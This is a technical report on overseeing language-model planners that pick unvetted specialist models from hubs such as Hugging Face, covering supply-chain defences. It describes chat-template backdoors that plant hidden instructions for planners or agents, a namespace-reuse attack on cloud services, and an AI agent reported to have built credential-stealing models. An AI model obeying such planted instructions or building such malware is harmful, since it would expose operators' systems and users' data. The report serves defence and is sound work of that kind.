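# Overseeing language models that delegate to unvetted specialist models

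## How a language model hands work to models it knows only by their descriptions

Some AI systems answer a request by dividing it among several models. A language model, called the planner, splits the request into subtasks and picks a specialist model for each. Each specialist model handles one kind of subtask, such as transcribing speech or translating Portuguese, and was usually made by a third party. The operator (the organisation that runs the planner and offers the system to users) may never have examined these models. The planner chooses among them by reading their descriptions, which consist of a name, some text by the model's author, a few tags and a download count.

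An operator who connects a planner to a public collection of models gets speech recognition, image analysis and translation without training anything, and gains new abilities whenever somebody uploads a better model. The drawback is that the operator then relies on models supplied by strangers.

### Model hubs and model cards

A model hub is a public site where anyone can upload or download models. The best known, Hugging Face, holds over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small applications, according to its *Hub documentation*. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder of files that its owner can change, and the site keeps a history of the changes. The files include the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and often some code.

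Most repositories also have a model card, where the author describes the model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. Hugging Face intends the cards to inform users of a model's limitations and biases. Authors can add metadata on tasks, languages and evaluation results, but much of this is optional, and authors differ widely in how much they write.

Whoever owns a hub also controls the search results, tags and download counts that planners rely on, and Hugging Face may soon have a new owner. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion, according to its chief executive's announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The sale had not closed by 4 December, and *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it still needed regulators' approval. The US Justice Department is asking whether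 the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", in the words of a Reuters report relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models to the hub, with more than 500. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware. Those pledges don't cover the order in which the hub lists models, and that order matters a good deal for a planner.

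### HuggingGPT and its four stages

The usual starting point for this design is *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), a system from Zhejiang University and Microsoft Research Asia that connected ChatGPT to the models on Hugging Face. Language models of the time mostly handled text alone, and smaller models trained for specific tasks still beat them on some of those tasks. The researchers reasoned that a short text can summarise what any model does, so a language model can manage other models by reading their descriptions. The operator can then add a model just by supplying its description, without any new programming.

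HuggingGPT works in four stages: task planning, model selection, task execution and response generation. Suppose an insurer's claims assistant works the same way, using hub models to read damage photos, transcribe calls and translate letters. A claims handler uploads two photographs of a dented car, a recording of the claimant's phone call and a scanned letter from a garage in Portugal, and asks whether the three sources agree about the damage.

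In the planning stage, the planner's prompt contains the task types that the system supports (24 in HuggingGPT), some worked examples and the conversation so far. The planner must return a list in a fixed format, with four fields for each subtask: its type, an identifying number, the numbers of any subtasks that must finish first, and its inputs. For the insurer's claim, the list might have four entries. Subtask 0 is to answer a question about the photographs (which panels are dented?), subtask 1 is to transcribe the call, subtask 2 is to extract the text from the scanned letter, and subtask 3 is to translate that text. Subtask 3 depends on subtask 2, so the planner writes a placeholder where the Portuguese text belongs, and the software fills it in later. Subtasks 0, 1 and 2 can run at the same time.

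Model selection then happens separately for each subtask, and most of it does not involve the language model. Ordinary software discards every model whose task type does not match, sorts the rest by number of downloads and keeps the top K. These K models form the candidate list, and only they and their descriptions reach the planner. The planner then makes a routing decision, which Shen and colleagues set up as a single-choice question. The planner returns the identifier of one model and a reason for the choice.

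The list is cut to K models because a prompt has limited room. Prompts can be far longer now than in 2023, but some cut is still necessary. At 100 words each, descriptions of 3 million models would run to 300 million words, and descriptions of a twentieth of them to 15 million. HuggingGPT's use of downloads to make the cut is easier to question. Shen and colleagues defend it in a footnote, saying that downloads reflect a model's popularity and quality to some extent. But a download shows only that somebody fetched the files, not that the model worked, let alone that it worked on material like the insurer's.

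Suppose the insurer has set K at 3, and these four invented models are the hub's most downloaded for transcription, listed in descending order.

| Model | Downloads last month | Description | On the candidate list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| voxline/english-large | 4,100,000 | Large speech-recognition model for English | Yes |
| openear/multi-base | 1,900,000 | Transcribes 60 languages; trained on audiobooks | Yes |
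| talkscribe/pro-v3 | 650,000 | The most accurate transcription you can get, whatever the audio | Yes |
| harbour/phone-calls | 12,000 | Trained on English telephone calls; error rates by accent and line quality below | No |

The recording is a telephone call, but the only model made for telephone calls is not on the shortlist, and the planner cannot find out that it exists. The planner may well choose the first of the three remaining models, which is for English and has the most downloads. In one of HuggingGPT's published examples, the planner explains its choice of an object detector partly by noting that "it has the highest number of downloads". Downloads can therefore count twice, first in making the shortlist and again in the planner's choice. Researchers have since measured how strongly planners favour popular models.

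The descriptions give a planner little to compare. In the samples that Shen and colleagues print, the description of a speech-recognition model reads "Fine-tuned XLSR-53 large model for speech recognition in English", which identifies the model and its job but not its accuracy. The description of an image-captioning model gives its job and the username of the person who trained it. Another, for a general text model, begins "If you already know T5, FLAN-T5 is just better at everything". A planner has no common measure for comparing a plain label with a boast, and a developer is free to write a description solely to get the model chosen.

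In the execution stage, the system sends each subtask's inputs to the chosen model and collects the output. HuggingGPT runs some common or slow models on local machines and reaches the others through a cloud service such as Hugging Face's, giving priority to the local copy where one exists. When the insurer uses a local copy, it runs a stranger's files inside its own network. A cloud call sends a recording of the claimant outside that network, and the recording may include a name, an address and an account of the accident.

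In the last stage, the planner receives the original request, the plan, the chosen models and their results, and writes a reply in ordinary language. Errors from earlier stages look like correct results at this point. If the caller said that the front door was not damaged and the transcription model dropped the "not", the planner will report a conflict between the call and the photographs, and the handler may suspect an honest claimant.

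One of HuggingGPT's own examples shows that its final reply can obscure disagreement between the models it calls. A user asked what the animal in a picture was and what it was doing. An image classifier returned "tiger" with a score of 0.89, but a captioning model described a zebra lying on a rock. A question-answering model ranked "sitting" (0.83) above "laying down" (0.74). The reply opened by describing a tiger lying down, with 77.8% confidence in the posture. That figure appears nowhere in the published outputs of the three models. A user who read only the opening would not learn that the models had disagreed.

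Shen and colleagues also asked three human experts to rate the system on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as planner, 93.89% of the selected models ran successfully, and the experts judged 84.29% of the selections a reasonable match for the request. The final answer satisfied the request in 63.08% of cases. Planners have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. The measures have aged less well than the design, because a selected model could run successfully and be a reasonable match even if a much better model ranked lower on the hub, or if the selected model did something harmful alongside its task.

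### The same design in 2026

The leading language models now take images and sound directly, and planners increasingly hand work to other language models as well as to narrow specialists. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested planners that create helper agents, or subagents, during a job. The planner gives each subagent a role, a model, some tools and instructions. It picks the model from a pool by reading a short description of each, much as HuggingGPT did. The planner could not answer or call tools itself, so it had to delegate.

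Every planner in the main test drew on the same pool of models. Averaged over eight kinds of task, the system scored 50.49 with GPT-5.4 as planner and 25.15 with Qwen3-30b-a3b, a much smaller open model. GPT-5-mini, the best of the pool's models when run alone, scored 24.41, so the system barely improved on it with the weaker planner but doubled its score with the stronger one. These scores reflect three skills (splitting the work, assigning it and combining the results), so they do not isolate how much of the gap comes from choosing the right model.

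Unlike on an open hub, the people who ran the test chose which models went into the pool and wrote the descriptions themselves from public information, so no model's developer could add an entry or polish its wording. Gao and colleagues also tested a method called SwarmExp, which draws lessons from earlier runs and adds them to the planner's prompt. Some of those lessons are "model cards" based on how a model behaved in past runs, whereas the cards on a hub are written by the model's author. The method improved results on several of the tasks.

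Some guidance on multi-agent systems assumes still more control. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* for organisations that configure and deploy every agent themselves. Even in these organisations, they warn, agents that are safe individually can fail together, for instance when other agents build on one agent's mistake. The insurer faces the same problem, with the added difficulty that it controls the planner but not the makers of the models that do the work.

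Instead of releasing a specialist for download, its owner can keep it on a private server and offer it as a remote agent that other systems call over the network. The owner then publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file that advertises the agent's skills to planners and gives its network address. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, defines a standard format for these cards. A planner can read an agent card much as it reads a description on a hub, but the operator can check less, because there are no model files to inspect and the owner can replace the model without changing the card.

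A third way to reach these models is through a commercial routing service. OpenRouter, for example, reports offering over 500 models from many companies through a single interface. Customers can name the model they want, and some services can also choose one for them. Using a routing service saves the operator from dealing with each supplier separately, but it adds another company between the operator and the model.

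Services that choose a model do not all choose in the way HuggingGPT does. Some use a trained router, a model (often a small one) that its makers have fitted to records of how each candidate performed on past requests. Given a new request *x*, the router computes a score *s*ᵢ(*x*) for each candidate *i*, typically an estimate of how well that candidate will answer. It then picks the candidate with the highest value of

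*s*ᵢ(*x*) − λ*c*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is the candidate's price and λ sets how heavily price counts. With λ at zero, the router simply picks the candidate that it expects to answer best.

Unlike a planner, a router of this kind does not read descriptions, so a flattering description cannot influence its choice, but anyone who can tamper with its performance records can. It also has no basis for choosing a model without a record. A planner can pick a model that appeared on the hub an hour ago, and it gives a written reason that an auditor can read, although that reason may not be what drove the choice. A simple router also does not split a request into parts. An operator can combine the two, using a planner to divide the work and a router to assign it, but must then protect both the planner's plan and the router's records.

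### What the insurer takes on trust

When the claims assistant sends the phone call to voxline/english-large, the insurer accepts four things it has not checked. The first is who made the model. The name "voxline" belongs to an account on the hub, and it is weak evidence of who runs that account. The model's four million downloads do not establish who made it either, because the people who downloaded it may have checked no more carefully than the insurer did.

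A repository can contain code as well as weights, and that code may run when the insurer's software loads the model. The weights could also hide a backdoor, harmful behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, but those scans don't test how a model behaves.

The insurer also has no evidence of how well the model works on its own calls. The description lists English speech recognition but includes nothing about bad lines, regional accents or callers upset by an accident they have just had, and the planner did not test the model before choosing it.

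Finally, what happens to the recording depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the insurer's own machines with no outside connection, the recording stays there. If it runs on a hosted service or as a remote agent, another company receives the claimant's voice and words, and may store the recording, train on it or pass it to someone else. A card can include a promise not to do so, but the planner cannot check whether the company keeps that promise.

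## Deciding which models the planner may reach, and fixing their identity

Before a planner reads any model descriptions, the operator has to decide which models the planner may choose from. The operator can allow every model on the hub, only those that pass certain rules, or only those in a closed catalogue that its staff have approved one by one. It must also make sure that the files it runs are the ones it meant to admit, because a name on a hub can pass to a new owner.

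### Open hub, filtered hub or closed catalogue

HuggingGPT used the open hub, which gives the widest coverage. If a claimant sends a letter in Estonian, the hub probably has a model that can translate it. The operator has almost no upkeep because nobody reviews the models, but anyone can make a model available to the planner by uploading it and getting enough downloads.

With a filtered hub, the operator writes rules and software admits every model that meets them. The rules might require a licence for commercial use, a publisher on an approved list or a file format that cannot carry code. Hugging Face also offers a coarse filter that lets an organisation block whole sections of the site for its members, such as all the small applications. A filter takes far less staff time than reviewing each model. However, the set of admitted models changes whenever somebody uploads one that fits the rules,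 without anyone at the operator approving it.

An operator can also choose from models that another company has screened. Hugging Face (2026) describes a collection of thousands of its hub's models on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, with new ones added weekly. The two companies start with models that are trending or that customers want. They review each licence, and repair or exclude any model that must run third-party code when it loads. Microsoft then copies the weights into its own storage and tests whether each model answers requests in the right format and how quickly. These tests don't measure accuracy on an insurer's phone calls. Because popularity helps a model get in, harbour/phone-calls, with its 12,000 downloads, could miss this collection just as it missed the planner's shortlist.

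A closed catalogue suits the insurer better. Its assistant handles four kinds of subtask, so a dozen models might cover nearly all of its work. When the Estonian letter arrives, the planner finds no suitable model and the letter goes to a human translator. The main drawback is upkeep. If each of the twelve models has four new versions a year, staff face 48 reviews. A general-purpose assistant, whose users may ask for anything, would get requests every day that no model in a closed catalogue could handle, so it might have to use a filtered hub instead. The insurer's staff can still try new models from the open hub on invented claims and approve the good ones. The insurer can't use a model within an hour of its release, but that matters little in claims handling.

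The catalogue only works, though, if each entry identifies particular files. Many systems store just a name.

### Why a name does not identify a model

A model's address on Hugging Face combines the author's name and the model's name, as in voxline/english-large. Nobody can register an author's name that is already in use, but a stranger can hold a well-known project's name. In May 2025, Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF*, asked a mailing list for Debian, a free operating system, whether any project member controlled the "Debian" organisation on Hugging Face. Hugging Face later transferred the name to the project. Until then, a user who trusted a model because it came from "Debian" would have been trusting an account whose owner the project could not identify.

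Names can also pass from one owner to another, and *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this. After an author deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account's name and create a model under the old model's name. Every program that fetches the model by name then receives the new owner's files.

Suppose voxline closes its account. Requests for voxline/english-large return an error and the insurer's transcription stops, which alerts staff to the problem. A stranger then registers the name "voxline", copies the old model card and uploads different files as english-large. Transcription resumes, and staff may well conclude that the fault has cleared.

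A company takeover can remove even that warning. If another firm buys voxline and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working. The redirect continues even after the firm deletes the old account. But if a stranger then registers the old name and recreates the model, the stranger's files take priority over the redirect. The insurer's transcription continues throughout, with no change to the insurer's own code.

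Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy Hugging Face models and put a green tick beside those Google had verified for deployment. Some of the ticked models were listed under author names that no longer existed on Hugging Face. The researchers registered one of these names and recreated the model, adding code that opened a connection back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container (a closed-off software environment). They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the permissions of the service running the model, and with them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

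Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. A daily scan can still miss a name that a stranger registers within hours of its deletion, unless Google also checks that the account is the same one as before. Saraf and Balassiano also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but when they published in September 2025, they reported no change by either and warned that the risk remained. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also lists Google's scans as the only fix. Microsoft's newer collection reduces the risk because a change of owner on the hub cannot alter weights that Microsoft has already copied, although Hugging Face does not present the collection as a response to the attack.

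The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects referring to models by names someone else could re-register. Some of these references were in documentation, example notebooks and default settings, so an operator who searched only their main program would miss them.

### Pinning and local copies

The operator can guard against a swap by pinning each model to one exact version, identified by its cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. Hugging Face tracks each repository's history with Git, which gives every saved version, or commit, a hash that depends on all the files in it.

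The insurer would pin voxline/english-large as follows:

1. Look up the hash of the current commit and download exactly that version.
2. Screen and test the downloaded files.
3. Write the full commit hash into the catalogue beside the name, along with a separate hash of each file.
4. Set the loading software to request that commit, and to refuse any model that has no hash in the catalogue.
5. Treat every later version as a new model and repeat the steps.

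In Hugging Face's libraries, the "revision" setting carries out the fourth step. It also accepts labels such as "main" or "v1.0", which the model's owner can move to different files, so only the full hash fixes the version. Some models also load a second model. A common example is an adapter, a small set of extra weights used with a large base model, and the insurer must then pin both.

Pinning a model to a specific commit still protects users if someone else takes over the model's name, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*. The new owner's repository will not contain the pinned commit, so a request for it should fail. The insurer would then have an outage but would not load the new owner's files.

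Pinning shows that the files are the ones the insurer reviewed, but not that they are safe. A pinned model also doesn't get its author's fixes until someone at the insurer approves a newer version. The hash doesn't cover the software that runs the model, which can update automatically on a service such as Foundry, so a pinned model's speed or output can still change slightly.

Models that the operator reaches over a network are harder to fix to one version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists missing version pinning as a common coding fault. For example, OpenAI can point the name "gpt-4o" at newer versions, whereas "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to a single dated release. A provider that repoints the general name can change the weights, built-in prompts and safety filters without notice. The recommended fix is to request the dated release, record it with every run and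 require formal approval for each update. Even then, the operator has to trust the provider, because it never holds the model files and so cannot hash them. An agent card may not list a dated release at all.

For models that can be downloaded, Saraf and Balassiano recommend that operators of sensitive systems also keep a local copy, made after screening. The claims assistant then loads voxline/english-large from the insurer's own storage without an outside connection, and keeps working if the author deletes the model or the hub goes offline. The insurer has to pay for the storage and restrict who can write to it, since anyone with write access could replace the model.

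Local copies also reduce an operator's dependence on a single company. Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry and Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, all offer models that come from Hugging Face, so a fault at Hugging Face can reach people who have never visited its site. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) recounted how AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. An operator that had recorded file hashes beforehand could check this for the models it used by downloading them again and comparing the hashes.

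### Signatures

A hash does not show who made the files, so the publisher can also sign them. Signing software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key that only the publisher holds. The insurer recalculates the hashes and checks the signature against the publisher's public key. The check fails if somebody has altered a file or signed with another key.

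The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, provides a tool for signing models and checking their signatures. A publisher can sign with an ordinary key or with a service called Sigstore, which ties the signature to a login, such as an email address or a company's automated build system, and records it in a public log. Anyone checking a Sigstore signature has to state whose login they expect. This matters because a stranger who takes over the name "voxline" can also sign files, and the signature will be valid for the stranger's own login. The insurer should therefore record the signer's identity when it first approves a model, and query any later version signed by someone else.

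Signatures are most useful when a model is updated. A pin can only keep the insurer on the old version, but a signature links the new version to the publisher of the old one. A signature does not show that the model is safe, because a publisher can sign a poisoned model, knowingly or not, and anyone who steals the publisher's key or login can sign any model in the publisher's name.

Few projects seem to make such checks. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects that refer to models with known security flaws. None of the recurring patterns they found in how the code handled those models included a check of the model's hash or publisher. These projects may be less careful than most, since they all refer to flawed models, and some may check models elsewhere. But Nguyen and colleagues argue that the wider problem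 is a lack of tools. Standard tools for ordinary software record the hash of each outside package and warn developers about known flaws, but nothing as mature exists for models.

If voxline does not sign its models, the insurer can sign its own copy after approving it. That signature shows only that the insurer approved these files, which is what the computers running the claims assistant need to check.

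### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable record of a model's name and version, its licence, the datasets and base model it was built from, its known limits, and links to further documents. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists the parts in a product, and software companies have adopted it for the outside components in their programs. If a dataset turns out to contain stolen medical records, an operator with complete bills of materials can find every affected model with one search.

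Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how complete such records would be for models on Hugging Face. They collected entries for 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each they generated a bill of materials with a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security. The tool also scores each record out of 100:

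score = *P* × Σ *w*ᵢ (*n*ᵢ / *N*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of fields filled in category *i*, *N*ᵢ is the number of fields in that category, and *w*ᵢ is the category's weight. Model-card information has a weight of 30, links to outside documents 10, and three other categories 20 each. *P* is a penalty that lowers the total when important fields are empty.

The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. Fields that the record's format requires were always present, but on average only 19.51% of the model-card category was complete. The shares for individual fields varied widely:

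| Field | Share of records with the field filled |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |
| Evaluation metrics | 0% |

Some of the gaps probably come from the tool rather than the models' authors. Seven model-card fields, including the last three in the table, were empty in all 97,940 records. Yet the sample included versions of Llama and Gemma, whose original cards have sections on intended use, and it is unlikely that nobody else in the sample wrote about the subject. The tool probably did not look for this information or could not recognise it in ordinary prose.

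Some of the gaps exist because authors left information out. Among models whose authors declared a dataset and linked to a research paper, 49.04% of the records listed technical limitations, compared with 7.16% among models whose authors did neither. The same tool produced both figures, so much of the difference probably comes from how much the authors wrote.

Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results. They checked 100 records by hand, but compared them with the tool's own score reports instead of the original model cards, so the check could not reveal information the tool had missed. Someone would have to read a random sample of cards to find out how much of the shortfall is due to information the cards' writers left out. The average of 54.31 reflects what one tool extracted, and probably understates what the cards contain.

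If a field is empty, the insurer should check the model card, because the author may have given the information there. A filled field shows only that the author made a claim, which may be inaccurate. In its own catalogue, the insurer can also record the commit hash, the file hashes, the signer, and the name of the employee who approved the model. It should include the base model too, because flaws can pass from one model to another.

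### Flaws inherited from other models

Many models on a hub are derived from others. A developer downloads an existing model, trains it further on new material (fine-tuning) and uploads the result under a new name. The new model may keep its parent's file format, code and weights, along with any flaws in them.

Nguyen and colleagues also traced this spread. They began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI, a security company, had flagged by January 2026 for flaws such as files that can run hidden code. Of these, 136 had fine-tuned children, 419 in total. Protect AI had also flagged 43 of the children.

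These numbers are small beside a hub of 3 million models, but they are probably too low. The researchers could count a child only if its author had named the parent in the model's metadata, which is optional. An unflagged model is also not necessarily clean, because it may never have been scanned. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had 24 children. Most had never been scanned, and only four had moved to a safer file format.

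The flagged sentiment model also shows the risk of ranking models by downloads. It had been downloaded more than 655,000 times, and 449 software projects referred to it, despite the public notice about its flaw. A planner that worked as HuggingGPT did would have counted those downloads in the model's favour. In total, 3,757 of the flagged models appeared in the code of at least one GitHub project, although the most frequently mentioned was one that Hugging Face made for testing. A program can mention a model in its code without ever loading it, so these figures measure possible exposure, not actual harm. They also exclude harmful behaviour introduced through training data, which the scanner does not check for.

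A warning about a model usually appears only on that model's page. Suppose harbour/phone-calls is a fine-tuned version of openear/multi-base, and a scanner later flags openear/multi-base. The page for harbour/phone-calls may not change, and the insurer's pinned copy will keep loading. If the catalogue records each model's base model, a search for openear/multi-base will bring up harbour/phone-calls, and the insurer can suspend it until somebody examines its files.

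## Screening model files for hidden code

Pinning means the insurer keeps using the files it reviewed, so the review has to catch anything malicious already in them. The weights can't do anything by themselves, but code stored with them may run as the model loads, before anyone asks for a transcript. Malicious code can copy passwords, let a stranger control the machine or use its processors to mine cryptocurrency.

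### How loading a model can run a program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python follows them in order when it opens the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL* that these instructions can call almost any Python function. This makes it possible to rebuild complicated objects, but it also lets an attacker run any command on the machine that opens the file.

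Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011, yet it remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained a pickle file and 21% offered models only in that format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

Some repositories also contain Python code. Loading software includes the standard neural network designs, but a model with an unusual design needs extra code that defines how its weights are used. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to refuse to run it unless the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. Once running, the code has the same permissions as any other program the user starts.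 On the insurer's server, it might be able to read every claim.

Code from an honest author can be risky too. One code-checking tool reported weaknesses in 7.7% of these repositories. Most were minor, such as poor error handling, but the tool also reported 4,415 cases of code downloading something else without verifying it. If a model's code does this, pinning the model to one version does not prevent later downloads from changing.

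Chat templates are a risk mainly with language models, such as one the insurer might use to translate letters. A template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. In GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computers, the template is in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel et al., 2026) points out that anyone can change the template with ordinary file-editing tools and no retraining. A malicious template can add instructions the user doesn't see, such as an instruction to insert a message to the planner in every letter the model translates.

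Most software restricts templates to producing text. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) warns that some model servers lack this protection. On those servers, a malicious template could run commands on the host machine.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a list describing them, so it contains no code to run. The loader also rejects any file whose contents don't match the list exactly. Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that this leaves no room to attach a hidden program.

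Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. The same repository may contain Python code, a chat template, configuration files and an old pickle copy of the weights, which authors often keep for older software. The format also does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

Configuration files hold only settings, but flaws in the software that loads them can make them dangerous. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (June 2026) described one such flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. On machines with a certain add-on installed, a model's configuration file could run an attacker's code without warning, even with "trust_remote_code" off. The flaw was present for six months before version 5.3.0 fixed it in March 2026. Pluto Security, which found it, estimated that the affected versions had been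 downloaded 232 million times.

*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three more flaws in July, in a library for image-generating models. An operator therefore has to keep its loading software up to date and check the models.

### Malicious models found in late 2026

In September 2026, an attacker began uploading fake versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The fakes mined cryptocurrency for the attacker on any machine that loaded them with "trust_remote_code" on, and some also gave the attacker remote control. Together they had more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained no neural network. A download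 does not mean an infection, and Pluto put the attacker's main earnings at about $5,000.

Hugging Face's automated scanners did not flag that model. They looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed the harmful behaviour in its Python code. Siddiq and colleagues had already run four common scanners on repositories that contain custom code, and none reported anything in the parts that run during loading. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the accounts behind the fakes after complaints, but the campaign continued, and 19 more repositories appeared within days.

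On 24 November, the software company JFrog found models that stole passwords, access keys and other credentials. It traced them to an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup reports that the agent uploaded a fake Llama model and tested it on its own machine. The model then stole the agent's credentials and posted them on Hugging Face, which exposed the operation.

Five hours later, the same account published another model. It had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no outside victims, and the person directing the agent has not been identified. If an agent can build a new fake in a few hours, an attacker can replace removed models with little effort.

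Two days after JFrog's discovery, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security site Malspark. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, which together had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Two came from one account and contained a hidden program that lets an attacker control a Windows computer. On 26 November, their owner changed the chat templates so that the models' output included a request to run a command that would start the program. Copies downloaded before then contained the program but not the request, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

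The other three models came from a second account. Their templates contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script whenever a user typed a certain common phrase. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but on that date KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the malicious files still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site. The Ollama file had the same hash as the Hugging Face copy.

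### How rare malicious models are

Five repositories in 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000. The true share is probably higher, because Düzgün counted only GGUF models that were still online. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found that 41 were malicious, or about one in 2,600, but described only two of these as real-world malware. Many of the others may have been experiments by researchers.

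These are good odds for an insurer that approves a dozen models. A general-purpose assistant on an open hub might load a thousand different ones. If each has a one in 2,600 chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is

1 − (1 − 1/2,600)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 32%

For a dozen models it is about 0.5%. Counting only the real-world malware, the figures fall to about 2% and 0.02%.

This calculation treats the planner's choices as random draws, but an attacker will try to make the planner more likely to choose a malicious model. The most popular fake Qwen2 model had more than twice the downloads of harbour/phone-calls, the insurer's telephone specialist, so a planner that ranked models by downloads, as HuggingGPT did, would have ranked the fake higher.

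*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. The fake had over 200,000 downloads and was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories when HiddenLayer identified it in May. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it copied the real model's entire description. A planner that compared the two descriptions would therefore have had little reason to prefer the real model. But a planner might not have triggered the malware, which ran only if the user started a script supplied with the model.

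A person looking through a repository might also notice things that its description leaves out. One of Ali and Case's malware samples posed as a model that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its main file was only 10.2 kilobytes. A planner that reads only descriptions cannot detect this mismatch. If the system loads whatever the planner picks, the malicious code runs before anyone has looked at the files.

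### Four checks before a model enters the catalogue

Before the planner can choose a model, an operator should screen it on a machine that holds no customer data. The simplest check is a rule on file formats. The insurer can admit safetensors files, reject pickle files by default and allow Python code only after an engineer has read it. For GGUF files, Düzgün provides a free tool that looks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running anything. It can also rebuild a clean file with the same weights. The rule should also reject any repository whose weights are missing or far too small for the model it describes.

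The next check is to run several scanners, which read a file without running it. Most look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, but harmless models sometimes need those functions too, so the scanners can raise false alarms. Hugging Face displays its own scan results beside the files. Its scanner warned about a model with over a million downloads that finds names in English text, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the source code of the library behind it to confirm that the model was safe. Researchers have also repeatedly got malicious files past scanners, so a clean result is not enough to admit a model.

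If the insurer needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it can use a restricted loader, which allows only functions on a safe list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has used one by default since version 2.6. But Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's loader would block. Some libraries turn this protection off so that their models will work.

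Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to solve this problem. It analyses a library's source code to work out which functions the library's models need, then blocks all others during loading. Loading takes about 2.6% longer as a result. In their tests, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. It controls only what a pickle file can do, so the insurer still has to check any separate Python code.

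The last check is to run the model in isolation and watch what it does. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads the model and then gives it made-up input of the right kind, such as a sound wave for a speech model. It records every request to open a file, start a program or connect to a network, and identifies which requests came from the model. It then compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a file of access keys and sending the contents to an outside address. Just loading the model would not be enough, because 19 of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face did nothing harmful until they were in use.

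Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools on the same 336 files that Kellas and colleagues had used:

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
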